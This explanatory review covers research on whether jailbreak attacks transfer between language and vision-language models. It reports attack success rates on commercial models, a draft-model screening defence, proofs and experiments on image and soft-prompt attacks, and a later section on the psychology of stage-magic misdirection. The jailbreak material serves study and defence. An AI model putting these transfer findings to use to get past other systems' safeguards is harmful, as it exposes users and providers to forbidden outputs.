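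Chang and colleagues checked their automatic judge against two people, who labelled 1,200 answers without knowing which model had written each one. Models from the same run agreed more than models from different runs, by 0.156 according to the human labels and 0.203 according to the judge's. The effect was real, though the judge may have exaggerated it.

### Commercial models in 2026

Recent studies still find that jailbreaks transfer to commercial models, but success rates differ widely between companies. In *JailBound*, attacks built on Qwen 2.5 14B succeeded least often on models from Anthropic and OpenAI and more often on Google's Gemini models. Several open models, including Vicuna and the newer Qwen 3.5 9B, were among the easiest targets. Being in the same family as the source model made little difference. Average success rates ranged from 36 to 50 percent on three smaller Qwen models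 and from 24 to 50 percent on four Llama models.

*Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar divide. On one set of questions, attacks built on Qwen2.5-Max succeeded 91 percent of the time on DeepSeek R1, another Chinese model, but 40 percent of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini. The paper attributes the difference to OpenAI's stronger safety training. *JailBound* is more cautious because its experiments cannot separate the effects of a model's training from those of the safeguards around it. A company may block a prompt before it reaches the model, and then the failed attack reveals nothing about the model's weaknesses.

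Separate success rates for each target also don't show whether the same prompt works on all of them. If 20 percent of prompts break one model and 20 percent break another, the two sets of prompts may be identical or may not overlap at all. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare 13 attacks in *SoK* and criticise existing benchmarks for reporting mainly success rates and neglecting transfer between models.

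### Screening prompts with small models

Defenders can use transfer too. A filter that checks only the prompt may miss a disguised request, while one that checks the answer can run only after the large model has written it. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) first have a very small model write 20 draft answers, which a separate safety model checks. If the safety model flags more than 15 percent of the drafts, the system refuses the request without sending it to the large model.

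A few unsafe drafts from the small model are enough to raise suspicion, even if the jailbreak doesn't work every time, because harmless prompts almost never produced any. Compared with a filter that read only the prompt, the system reduced missed attacks by 32.4 percent on average. The reduction was 57 percent for attacks with unreadable text but less than 8 percent for a more readable kind. Both let through 98 percent of harmless prompts. The system caught attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while checking the large model's finished answer could take over five minutes.

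Some of this success may not depend on transfer in the strict sense. One of the two small models, OPT-125M, had no safety training, so it may produce unsafe drafts simply because it doesn't refuse. An attacker who knows about the system could also look for prompts that only the large model can interpret. Cai and colleagues expect such prompts to be difficult to find because the models break text into different units.

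## Why attacks on a model's internal representations rarely transfer

In 2024, two research teams tried to make jailbreak images transfer between *vision-language models*, which take in a picture along with text and write an answer. Both teams almost completely failed. If such images did transfer, an attacker could develop one on a free model, attach it to a forbidden request, and get an answer from a commercial model. The failures are surprising because altered pictures transfer between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks transfer between language models.

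### Jailbreak images that work on only one model

A typical vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder such as CLIP turns the picture into lists of numbers. A small network called the *connector* converts these into the kind of lists the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the text.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 vision-language models, 18 of which they built themselves. The models differed in their encoders, language models and training. The researchers adjusted each picture to make harmful answers more likely, without requiring it to look like anything. Claude 3 Opus, a language model, scored the answers for being both harmful and useful.

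Every picture worked on the model it was built on, including for new requests, but had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared an encoder or a language model with the original. A picture built on eight models at once worked on all eight, and took about as many steps to build as a picture for one model, but it failed on every model outside the group. Among image classifiers, by contrast, Liu and colleagues' untargeted attacks built on four networks nearly always fooled a fifth.

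The exceptions involved nearly identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues used four models that started with the same encoder, language model and connector, then trained three of them on extra data. A picture built on the first model raised the scores of the other three from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with about 87.5 percent on the first. Pictures also transferred to later versions of the same model, but less well the longer that model had trained. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the score was about 40 percent, compared with 30 percent without an attack.

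Pictures built on eight near-copies of a model raised the score on a ninth almost to the maximum, with one exception. No picture transferred to the model whose connector was trained alone before being trained together with the language model, which suggests that the connector is important.

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) studies Chameleon, a family of models that learn from pictures and text together from the start. Chameleon converts a picture into 1,024 symbols and processes them like words. One picture built on the smaller Chameleon model jailbroke it on 72.5 percent of new requests, but the same picture never worked on the larger Chameleon model. On LLaVA-1.6, which has a separate encoder, the picture succeeded 10 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for requests without an attack. Attack text built on the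 smaller Chameleon model succeeded 41.3 percent of the time on LLaVA-1.6.

The 72.5 percent figure overstates how well the picture worked. To calculate gradients, Rando and colleagues had replaced the step that turns pictures into symbols with an approximation. When they restored the original step in a related test, pictures of this kind failed even on the model used to make them. Pictures made with a different approximation still worked on that model for 47.5 percent of requests, but they also failed on the larger model, so the first approximation alone doesn't explain the lack of transfer.

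### The same function with different representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer because models trained on similar data compute similar functions. They say attacks on a model's internal representations usually can't, because each model represents its inputs in its own way.

They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network turns a picture x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers. It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score:

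f(x) = w·φ(x)

A second network contains the same information in another form. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, meaning a way of mixing the H numbers that can be undone. Its weights are Qᵀw, which compensate for the mixing:

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·(QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x)

The two networks therefore give the same score to every picture. An *input-space attack* adds a perturbation δ to a picture x. Since x + δ is also a picture, both networks give it the same score, and the attack harms both equally.

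A *representation-space attack* leaves the picture unchanged and adds a perturbation d to the list of numbers inside the network. This changes the first network's score by w·d and the second network's score by (Qᵀw)·d. The harm is the same only if

(Qᵀw − w)·d = 0

A particular d may satisfy this condition by chance, but every d satisfies it only if Qᵀw = w, which means the two networks have identical weights.

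For example, suppose the first network represents a picture as (2, 1) and has weights (3, 4), for a score of 10. The second represents the same picture as (1, −2) and has weights (4, −3), which also gives 10. Adding (0.6, 0.8) to the first network's representation raises its score by 5. Adding the same numbers to the second network's representation leaves its score unchanged, because 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. But if an attacker instead alters the picture so that the first network represents it as (2.6, 1.8), the second represents it as (1.8, −2.6), and both scores rise to 15.

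The result for input-space attacks is almost true by definition, because two networks that compute the same function make the same mistakes. Real networks compute only similar functions, so attacks transfer imperfectly between them. The result for representation-space attacks is more informative, because it shows that these attacks can fail to transfer even between networks that behave identically.

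### How much harm survives a random rotation

To estimate how much of the harm transfers, Gupta and colleagues assume that Q is a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. As with the simple classifiers that weight pixels, the best attack on the first network points in the same direction as its weights w, and the share of the harm that it also does to the second network is a cosine:

R = w·(Qw) / |w|² = cos θ

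where θ is the angle between w and Qw.

A random rotation makes Qw point in a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random list of H numbers with length 1. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/H on average. When H is large, R approximately follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√H, and its average size is

average of |R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

With H = 4,096, a common size for language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is about 1.2 percent. R is negative half the time, and in those cases the attack slightly helps the second network.

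Quadrupling H only halves the average size of R, but the chance of strong transfer falls much faster. The probability that |R| is at least t is at most 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). For H = 4,096, the chance that at least a tenth of the effect survives is less than 3 in a billion.

Attacks transferred between Liu and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers despite small cosines, but those networks all received the same altered picture and had similar boundaries around the correct label. A representation-space attack has no such shared structure to use when the models' representations differ by a random rotation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation, so the 1.2 percent is an estimate for an idealised case, not a prediction for any two actual models.

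### Tests on image classifiers

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten image classifiers with the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Each was about 95 percent accurate. They took 20 pictures from one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign them to another chosen class. They added the perturbation either to the pictures or to the representations at one of the network's layers.

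Perturbations added to the pictures worked on new networks about as often as on the source networks, or slightly less often. Perturbations added to the representations worked well on the source networks but much less often on new ones. The main exception was the first layer, where attacks occasionally transferred, possibly because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

Enlarging the perturbations made the attacks stronger on the source networks but didn't improve transfer, and neither did building the attacks on three, five or seven networks instead of one. According to the theory, adding networks doesn't help representation-space attacks because averaging preserves what the networks have in common, and networks that arrange their representations independently have little in common.

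### Soft prompts

A language model normally looks up a list of numbers for each word or word fragment in its input. With a *soft prompt*, the attacker supplies the lists directly. These lists don't have to correspond to any words, so nobody could type a soft prompt into a chat window. Because the numbers can change in tiny steps, the attacker can use gradients to adjust them, as with the pixels of a picture.

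Gupta and colleagues built soft prompts of 80 such lists to make language models comply with harmful requests. A soft prompt fits another model only if that model's lists have the same length, so they divided eight models into three groups by list length. They attacked each model five times and tried the resulting soft prompts on the other models in its group. Almost none of the soft prompts made the other models' answers more harmful.

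The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the attacks were unstable, and some barely worked on the source model, so we can learn little from their failure to transfer. Second, for the comparison with text attacks, Gupta and colleagues relied on earlier results from Zou and colleagues, who used different models. Still, even the soft prompts that worked well on their source model rarely affected another model.

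Attacks did transfer when the models' representations were aligned. The researchers trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three different datasets and saved versions during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts built on one of these models consistently transferred to others, often with no loss of effectiveness.

Two measures of similarity help explain the difference. The first is the average cosine between two models' representations of the same text, which was above 0.9 for any two of the related models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones. The second, CKA, compares how each model arranges a whole set of texts, and it doesn't change if one model's representations are rotated. It was above 0.99 for the related models, but some unrelated pairs also reached 0.99.

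Two models can therefore arrange texts in nearly the same pattern but along different directions, like the two networks in the proof. The neighbour-based measure that Angell and colleagues used to predict the transfer of text jailbreaks ignores rotations too. Rotations matter for soft prompts but not for text, which each model converts into its own representation. If models are converging only in how they arrange their inputs, soft prompts will not necessarily transfer better.

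The experiment can't show that alignment alone restored transfer, because the 13 models had nearly everything else in common as well.

### Why a picture may act like an internal attack

Gupta and colleagues then returned to vision-language models, using Zou and colleagues' search method to build jailbreak text on two of 16 models at a time. They tested the text on the other 14 without any picture. A single attack could succeed 100 percent of the time on some models and never on others. Attacks tended to transfer better to models that had the same language model as the two source models, while sharing an encoder made little difference.

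These models came from the same collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used, so general robustness can't explain why the image attacks failed to transfer. But without an image, a vision-language model works much like an ordinary language model. The test therefore confirms that text attacks transfer, but it doesn't show why image attacks fail to.

Jailbreak images seem to contradict the proof. A picture is an input, so by the proof's definitions, a jailbreak image is an input-space attack and should be able to transfer. Gupta and colleagues reply that text is the real data for these models, while a picture acts more like a change to their internal activity. They compare it to "a Neuralink implant in a human brain". The comparison suits models built by attaching an image encoder to a language model already trained on text. It suits Chameleon less well, because Chameleon learned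 from text and images together, and Gupta and colleagues did not test models of that kind.

They did find evidence that the connector causes the problem. They compared how different vision-language models represented the same pictures at several stages. Just after the connector, no two models had similar representations. In the language model's last layer, the representations were very similar across models built on the same language model.

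The researchers then skipped the encoder and connector and directly optimised the numbers that the language model receives. These attacks did transfer to other vision-language models, which agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that a differently trained connector was enough to block transfer. However, such an attack is essentially a soft prompt, so it probably transfers only when the language models are closely related.

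### Image attacks that transfer to commercial models

Several newer studies report that image attacks do transfer to commercial vision-language models. Most of these attacks make a model misinterpret a picture rather than answer a forbidden request.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used three CLIP encoders to alter pictures so that a model would describe a different, chosen picture. No pixel value changed by more than 16 steps out of 255. The attack succeeded 95 percent of the time on GPT-4o, 78 percent on Gemini 2.0 and 29 percent on Claude 3.5. This standard of success was lenient, because the description only had to be somewhat similar to that of the chosen picture. The description included all the chosen picture's keywords in only 13, 11 and 3 percent of cases, respectively.

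*ADVEDM* (2025) describes two attacks built on four public encoders that also worked on these companies' models. Their success rates were about 20 and 30 percent lower than those of attackers who had some knowledge of the target.

These results may differ from the failed jailbreaks because their source and target models have the same or similar image encoders. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined this by dividing transfer into two steps. The perturbation must first disturb the target's encoder, and the disturbance must then pass through the connector and language model and change the answer.

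Attacks built on one CLIP encoder to make models describe pictures wrongly succeeded 55.4 percent of the time on LLaVA, which uses the same type of CLIP encoder. They succeeded 39.0 percent of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2 percent on InternVL3, which use different encoders. Attacks built on three CLIP encoders, with randomly varied copies of each picture, succeeded on 80.0 percent of pictures for GPT-4o, 66.8 percent for Gemini 2.0 and 81.7 percent for the newer GPT-5.4.

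Sharing an encoder therefore seems to help, but attacks often transferred without it. A shared encoder doesn't guarantee transfer either, because Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images failed even on models with the same encoder. Zhang and colleagues found one possible reason when they compared the fifth of a picture that was most important to the encoder with the fifth that was most important to LLaVA's answer. The overlap was 0.112, where 1 would be a perfect match and two randomly chosen fifths would score about 0.111.

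The attack's goal probably matters more than the encoder. Vision-language models all learn to describe what a picture shows, so they compute similar functions from pictures to descriptions. A perturbation that makes several encoders represent a dog as a cat exploits something those functions share. Training doesn't teach models a common response to a meaningless pattern that happens to override refusals, so the pattern's effect depends on the details of one connector and language model. On this view, the attacks on descriptions are input-space attacks in practice, while most jailbreak images behave like representation-space attacks.

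Gupta and colleagues list similar differences between their attacks and image attacks that others had found to transfer. Some of the attacks that transferred made meaningful changes to the picture, some made the model give generally toxic answers rather than comply with a request, and some worked on only one request. Gupta and colleagues could not tell which difference was decisive.

### A jailbreak image that does transfer

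The hardest case for this explanation is a single jailbreak image that works on many requests and several models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one built on Qwen2-VL 7B. The attack also adds text to each request, so the table separates the effect of the image from that of the text. It shows how often four other models gave harmful answers to one set of requests.

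| Target model | Plain request | Added text only | Added text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |

The image made a large difference on the other three models but added almost nothing on LLaVA-1.6, where the text alone was enough. Without these comparisons, LLaVA-1.6 would look like the best example of transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues had found a similar problem in an earlier claim of success, where the target gave nearly the same harmful answer without the image.

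The effect was smaller on commercial models. With a milder set of requests, the attack raised the rate of harmful answers from 26 to 39 percent on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28 to 42 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 6 to 16 percent on Claude 3 Haiku. All three are small versions of their companies' models, and these figures don't separate the effect of the image from that of the text.

The image transferred only because Cui and colleagues restricted what it could look like. Without those restrictions, the attack worked on 63 percent of requests to its source model, but on only 2 percent of requests to Qwen2.5-VL and 9 percent to GLM-4.1V. Schaeffer and colleagues had suspected that their pictures failed to transfer because the attacker had too much freedom. Zou and colleagues' search chose about 20 word fragments, which allows roughly 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels,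 the number of combinations has nearly two million digits, so there is almost always one that breaks a given model, or even eight models, by exploiting quirks specific to them.

The restricted images contained smooth shapes that resembled letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that the images transfer because vision-language models commonly learn to recognise writing, whatever their design. If so, the images relied on an ability the models share, which is consistent with the finding that attacks on representations specific to one model rarely transfer.

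## What a magic trick exploits that spectators share

Jailbreak images that fail to transfer exploit quirks of a single model. A magician who performs for strangers can't rely on one spectator's quirks, so a trick has to exploit something nearly everyone in the audience shares, such as a limit on attention, an expectation about how objects move, or a habit of reasoning. Sometimes they share only a viewpoint, because they all sit in front of the magician and the magician's hand blocks their view.

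### One coin and three kinds of misdirection

To discover how a trick works, a spectator has to perceive the secret action, remember it, and realise what it was for. Kuhn and colleagues classify misdirection by whether it disrupts perception, memory or reasoning. They divide perceptual misdirection into techniques that steer attention and techniques that would fool even someone paying full attention, such as blocking the view.

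The French Drop, in which the magician only pretends to pass a coin from the right hand to the left, can use all of them. The table lists techniques that Kuhn and colleagues describe, along with what the audience must share for each to work.

| Step disrupted | What the magician does | What spectators must share |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (view) | Covers the coin with the left hand while it drops into the right palm | A seat from which the left hand blocks the view |
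| Perception (attention) | Looks at the left hand and talks about it | A tendency to look where other people look |
| Memory | Waits before opening the left hand, and later reminds everyone that it held the coin | Memories that fade quickly and absorb suggestions |
| Reasoning (beliefs) | Taps the left hand on the table while secretly tapping a real coin underneath | The beliefs that a hidden object still exists and that a sound comes from the movement that goes with it |
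| Reasoning (motives) | Reaches into a pocket for a wand and leaves the coin there | A readiness to accept an obvious reason for an action |

The first technique depends on viewing angle and hardly on psychology. It fools anyone in the right seat, but someone at the side of the stage might see the coin. The other techniques depend on spectators having similar minds.

### Looking without seeing

People can look straight at a secret action and still miss it, an effect psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. *Misdirection, attention and awareness* (Kuhn and Findlay, 2010) used a video of a magician who made a lighter vanish by dropping it in full view while drawing attention elsewhere. According to De Lucas and Duñabeitia, most viewers didn't see the lighter fall, and people could miss it even when they were looking at or near the right place.

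Viewers who reported seeing the lighter fall might only have guessed, since dropping it is an obvious way to make it vanish. Kuhn and Findlay therefore made a second version of the video with the fall digitally removed. A viewer who was guessing would report a drop in either version. The researchers concluded from the comparison that the reports reflected what people saw rather than what they had worked out.

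Barnhart and Goldinger (2014), in *Blinded by magic*, found similar blindness with a coin that vanishes from under one napkin and reappears under another. Many viewers missed the coin's movement, although it lasted about half a second in full view. Unlike in earlier tricks, the people who saw the coin move did move their eyes differently from those who didn't. So where people look matters in some tricks, but it does not fully determine what they see. People also misjudge how they spotted a secret action. In a study of four tricks that De Lucas and Duñabeitia review, those who detected the method were more likely to believe they had looked directly at it, but an eye tracker showed that most had seen it in their peripheral vision.

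A limit on attention is only useful to a magician if it affects the whole audience at the right moment. The best evidence that this happens comes from another study in the review, which found that people watching the same trick tended to blink at the same times, and that these blinks clustered around the magician's secret actions rather than the impossible effects. De Lucas and Duñabeitia interpret the blinks as a sign that attention had briefly relaxed. The study suggests that spectators share the timing of their attention as well as its limits, though it does not show that blinking made anyone miss the method.

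Magicians have many ways to create such moments. Kuhn and colleagues describe carrying out the method just after a joke or a climax, or before the trick seems to have begun. For example, a magician who pretends to eat a lighter may have got rid of it before raising the empty hand. By the time the trick appears to start and spectators watch the hand closely, the lighter is already gone.

De Lucas and Duñabeitia consider attention the best-supported mechanism in the science of magic, with 17 of the 55 studies they reviewed. But they had substantial concerns about the methods of five of those 17, compared with two of the other 38. The median study in the review had 50 participants. The general finding that people can miss what they are looking at is therefore more secure than the exact rates at which they miss it.

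### A throw that never happens

As well as missing things when their attention is elsewhere, people can see things that didn't happen because they expected them. In the *vanishing ball illusion*, a magician throws a ball into the air and catches it twice, then pretends to throw it again while keeping it in the hand. Many people see the ball rise and disappear.

In 1900, the psychologist Norman Triplett tried the trick on schoolchildren, secretly dropping a ball behind a desk before pretending to throw it one last time. *No need for a social cue!* (Thomas and Didierjean, 2015) recounts that 47 percent of them saw a ball go up and vanish. Kuhn and Land repeated the experiment with a video in *There's more to magic than meets the eye* (2006) and reported that 63 percent of viewers saw the illusion. Fewer people saw it when the magician looked at the hand hiding the ball instead of up, so Kuhn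 and Land concluded that viewers use the magician's gaze to work out where the ball is.

Thomas and Didierjean suspected that the magician's looking up did not help create the illusion, and that the magician's looking at the hand spoiled it by drawing attention to the secret. They tested this on 252 students in three experiments. They counted someone as seeing the illusion only if the person said the ball had risen and marked its last position above the magician's hand.

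| Experiment | Saw the illusion when the magician looked up | What the magician did instead | Saw the illusion then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and Land | 68% | Looked at the hand on the last throw | 32% |
| Thomas and Didierjean, first | 67.7% | Wore a black mask over the head | 71.0% |
| Thomas and Didierjean, second | 73.3% | Looked at the camera throughout | 87.5% |
| Thomas and Didierjean, third | 70.0% | Looked at the hand on the last throw | 32.5% |
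| Thomas and Didierjean, third | 70.0% | Looked at the hand throughout | 42.5% |

The first row uses the percentages that Thomas and Didierjean give for Kuhn and Land's study. According to *Magic trick fools us but not our eyes* (Jarrett, 2006), the study had only 38 viewers, and half saw each version, so the difference between 63 and 68 percent is one person.

Hiding or fixing the magician's gaze did not significantly change how many people saw the illusion, but about half as many saw it when the magician looked at the hand. The hand's movement and the two earlier throws seem to be enough to make people expect a ball, though De Lucas and Duñabeitia cite an experiment in which some people saw the illusion without the earlier throws. In a version with a coin, more people saw the coin rise when they heard a matching sound, but the sound did not make the illusion stronger for those who saw it.

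Spectators share experience of the physical world. Anyone who has watched people throw things expects an upward sweep of the arm to send an object into the air. Knowledge learned early in life may matter most. In one of the reviewed studies, people found tricks more surprising when they broke physical principles that children learn earlier.

The illusion also hid the method. People who saw the ball rise tended to think that an accomplice had caught it above the top of the screen or that someone had edited the video. Those who didn't see it rise usually suggested that the magician had hidden it in a hand or sleeve, or had dropped it. So about a third of viewers were fooled by neither the effect nor the method.

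A harder test is whether people will see an object that was never there. *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick* (2016) describes an online experiment with 420 viewers who each watched five silent videos. In the first four, a magician took an object from a cup and performed with it. The object was a coin, a ball, a poker chip, a silk handkerchief or a crayon, depending on the group. In the fifth, the magician pretended to take something from the cup and make it vanish, but both hands were empty throughout.

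When asked to describe the last video, 32 percent of viewers wrote that the magician had made something disappear. Most of them didn't name an object, but 11 percent of all viewers did. Of these 45 people, 39 named the object from the earlier videos and the other six named a coin. Viewers also rated how impossible the event seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 29 among those who had named an object, 8 among those who had mentioned only "something", and 1 among everyone else.

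The ratings suggest that the people who named an object weren't just describing the magician's gestures. Viewers wrote their descriptions after each video ended, so the experiment can't fully separate seeing from remembering. But nobody had asked them a leading question or told them there was an object. The videos created the expectation, and it was specific enough for strangers to report the same missing coin or ball.

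### Hidden parts that people see anyway

When one object partly covers another, people see the covered object as continuing behind it, an effect called *amodal completion*. Camí gives the example of the linking rings, one of which has a gap. While the magician's hand covers the gap, the audience sees a whole ring and doesn't wonder what is behind the hand. Similarly, a hollow half-ball looks like a complete ball from the front.

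This still happens when people know the secret. Someone who has held the hollow shell will see a full ball when the magician turns it around, because the visual system fills in the hidden part from the curve of the visible surface. Knowing the secret helps more with a trick like the falling lighter, because the spectator then knows what to watch for, while someone looking at the front of the shell has nothing more to see.

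The opposite illusion is that a hidden space looks empty. It helps magicians hide coins behind fingers and supports behind people who seem to float. In one experiment that De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe, people who had learned the secret of such a trick did not rate it as significantly less magical. They still had the experience despite knowing the method, but a magician still has to keep the secret for the trick to seem impossible.

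According to *The Other Side of Magic*, tricks of this kind need little skill because automatic processes in the spectator produce most of the effect. They are also very hard to figure out, even after several viewings, whereas repetition weakens many other tricks. The processes are so automatic that experienced magicians may not realise how much their tricks depend on them.

Completion may not require vision. Researchers adapted three tricks with flexible materials such as rope so that people could follow them without seeing. In one, the magician seems to cut a rope in half but really cuts off a small piece near the end. De Lucas and Duñabeitia report that the adapted tricks seemed about as magical as the originals. This suggests people were misled by how they imagined the hidden rope, not only by how it looked.

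### What people remember and what they infer

People rebuild their memories from fragments, so a suggestion can become part of what they remember. In one experiment that Kuhn and colleagues describe, a performer bent a spoon, put it on a table and said it was still bending. Some viewers later remembered seeing it bend on the table. Magicians use the same weakness when they recap a trick and casually say the spectator shuffled the cards, even though the magician did.

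Magicians also leave time between the method and the effect so that people forget the details, but the delay can be too long. *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick* notes that in a study of vanishing poker chips, viewers found the trick more magical when the magician revealed the empty hand sooner. Camí describes the same research as showing that the best delay is neither very short nor very long.

The Princess Card Trick relies on the small capacity of short-term memory. A spectator silently chooses one of a few cards, and when the magician shows the cards again, the chosen one is gone. Every other card is different too, but the spectator was concentrating on one card and doesn't remember the rest well enough to notice. The magician doesn't need to know which card anyone chose, so the trick can work on a whole audience at once, even if people pick different cards.

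A spectator who sees and remembers everything may still reach the wrong conclusion. In the Egg Bag trick, an egg appears and disappears inside a cloth bag. The magician pretends to sneak the egg under one arm and then shows the seemingly empty bag. Spectators who think the egg is under the magician's arm pay little attention to the bag, which has a secret compartment.

Even an implausible false explanation can keep spectators from finding a trick's secret. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe an experiment with a card trick whose secret was that all the cards were identical. Hearing a single unlikely explanation kept people from finding this simple answer. Even after the researchers ruled out that explanation and asked for another, 80 percent of participants failed to find the secret. They assumed that no simpler solution existed.

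Some assumptions that magicians exploit come from culture rather than from how the mind works. Kuhn and colleagues point out that most people think that a trick has one fixed ending, that it starts when the performer says so, and that nobody would spend weeks preparing something that looks improvised. Any audience that knows what a magic show is will probably share these assumptions, but another magician will not.

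### How a routine can fool nearly everyone

The vanishing ball fooled about two thirds of viewers, and the phantom object about one third. These rates seem to conflict with Camí's claim that stage routines work on practically everyone. Much of the difference probably comes from how researchers choose and measure tricks.

An experiment usually isolates one technique and measures one result, such as whether people saw the ball rise. It also works best with a trick that fools only some people, because researchers can't see whether a change improves a trick that always succeeds. For this reason, Cole and Millett (2023), in *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic*, deliberately weakened the French Drop, which then fooled only 21 percent of people. Such laboratory rates are weak evidence of how well a magician would do when trying to fool everyone.

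The phantom vanish experiment shows how much the choice of trick matters. Besides the empty-handed video, each viewer described three ordinary tricks, giving 1,260 descriptions. The tricks came across as magic in 97.3 percent of them, and only 18, or 1.4 percent, gave the correct method. This is close to Camí's figure. But viewers had to say what the video showed, not how the trick worked, so some may have guessed the method without mentioning it.

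A routine can also fool far more people than any one of its techniques. Suppose a third of spectators notice the secret action, half of those remember it at the climax, and half of those realise what it was for. The share who discover the method is

1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12

or about 8 percent, even though no single step stopped more than two thirds of the people who reached it. These numbers are invented, and people who notice more may also remember more, which would make the final share larger. But Camí does report that spectators who notice when the magician carries out the method rarely manage to work out the trick.

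Techniques can also protect one another. Barnhart and Goldinger describe an earlier trick in which a magician drops both a lighter and a cigarette. The lighter falls while viewers watch the magician adjust the cigarette. The cigarette falls just as the magician reveals that the lighter has gone, so the first effect distracts viewers from the second method. When magicians repeat an effect, they often switch methods, so a guess that was right the first time may be wrong the second.

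Other techniques adapt the trick to the spectator. People asked for a number between 1 and 10 often say seven, but a magician who counts on this prepares another ending in case they don't. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of an envelope that contains a prediction for each number from 1 to 4. The magician takes out only the one that matches the spectator's choice. Such a trick can fool everyone, whatever number they choose, as long as they all assume there was only one prediction.

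The tricks magicians perform are the ones that worked on earlier audiences. *Expertise in magicians* (Kuhn, Cole and Pailhes, 2025) describes each performance as an informal experiment, after which magicians can adjust their methods and pass on what worked. Over many performances, this should remove tricks that depend on something only a few spectators share.

How well this selection works depends on the feedback magicians get. Kuhn and colleagues surveyed 197 magicians, who averaged more than 26 years of experience, and found that they mostly judged their performances by watching the audience's reactions and rarely used questionnaires or focus groups. An audience may applaud a trick that some of its members have seen through, so magicians could easily overestimate how many people they fool. Moving a trick into the laboratory can also change it. Camí notes that the few studies to compare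 live and laboratory performances of the same trick found quite different results. A good live routine probably fools well over two thirds of spectators, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Whether magicians know why their tricks work

Some researchers have argued that centuries of performing have given magicians special insight into the human mind, perhaps better than scientists' insight. Cole and Millett tested this idea with the French Drop. They showed people videos in which a magician either did or did not follow standard advice, and asked which hand held the coin at the end. Each version had 48 viewers.

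| Advice tested | Fooled when the magician followed it | Comparison | Fooled in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the audience see your gaze | 9 of 48 | Head hidden | 9 of 48 |
| Look at the empty hand | 12 of 48 | Looked at the hand with the coin | 14 of 48 |
| Move only the empty hand | 11 of 48 | Moved both hands equally | 9 of 48 |
| Tense the empty hand as if it held the coin | 3 of 48 | Did not tense the hand | 9 of 48 |

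None of the advice made a significant difference. The suggestion about muscular tension came from Teller, a famous magician, and the result was in the opposite direction from the one expected. Cole and Millett argue that attention has nothing to do with this trick. The hand that seems to take the coin hides it as it drops into the other palm, so even a spectator staring at the right place can't see it.

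This argument is more convincing than the numbers, because the groups were small and the statistical evidence for no effect was weak. Most of the videos also ended with the magician opening the empty hand, which may have revealed that the coin was in the other one. When Cole and Millett repeated the tension test and stopped the video before that point, the share of people fooled rose from 12.5 to 25 percent, but tension still made no difference. We don't know whether the advice would matter in a version that fools most people.

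Other studies have reached similar conclusions, including Thomas and Didierjean's study of a masked magician and two that De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe. In one of those two, a coin vanish was less convincing when viewers could see the magician's face. In the other, a card routine, the magician's patter did not affect whether people noticed a visible mark on a card.

Cole and Millett also tested a claim about the British magician Derren Brown, who supposedly makes people think of a king by using words that end in "king". Of 600 people who read instructions on a screen, 20.7 percent chose a king after the words "start thinking" and 19.3 percent after the word "choose", which is no real difference. They warn that magicians may claim to use subtle psychology when the real method is ordinary, such as a hidden compartment. Even an honest magician may give too much credit to a gesture that happens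 to accompany a successful trick.

Some of magicians' beliefs about their tricks have held up. An experiment supported a magician's suggestion that a curved hand movement draws people's eyes away from a hidden object better than a straight one. Another study found that a magician's words and gestures made people more likely to think of the three of diamonds, although Cole and Millett believe this result was a false positive. Magicians are also right that many tricks get weaker when the audience sees them again. Their advice about gaze is useful in at least one trick, since the vanishing ball failed for many viewers when the magician looked at the wrong hand.

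Gustav Kuhn had run several of the field's early experiments, but in the 2025 paper he and his co-authors also rejected the idea that magicians have special insight into cognition. They asked the magicians they surveyed to predict how impressed people would be if a performer correctly named a number a spectator was thinking of. The magicians expected ratings to rise steeply as the range of possible numbers grew from 1–4 to any number at all. In an earlier experiment, however, audiences had been almost as impressed by the narrowest range as by the widest. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the magicians were thinking about the odds of a lucky guess, while spectators assumed the performer wasn't guessing.

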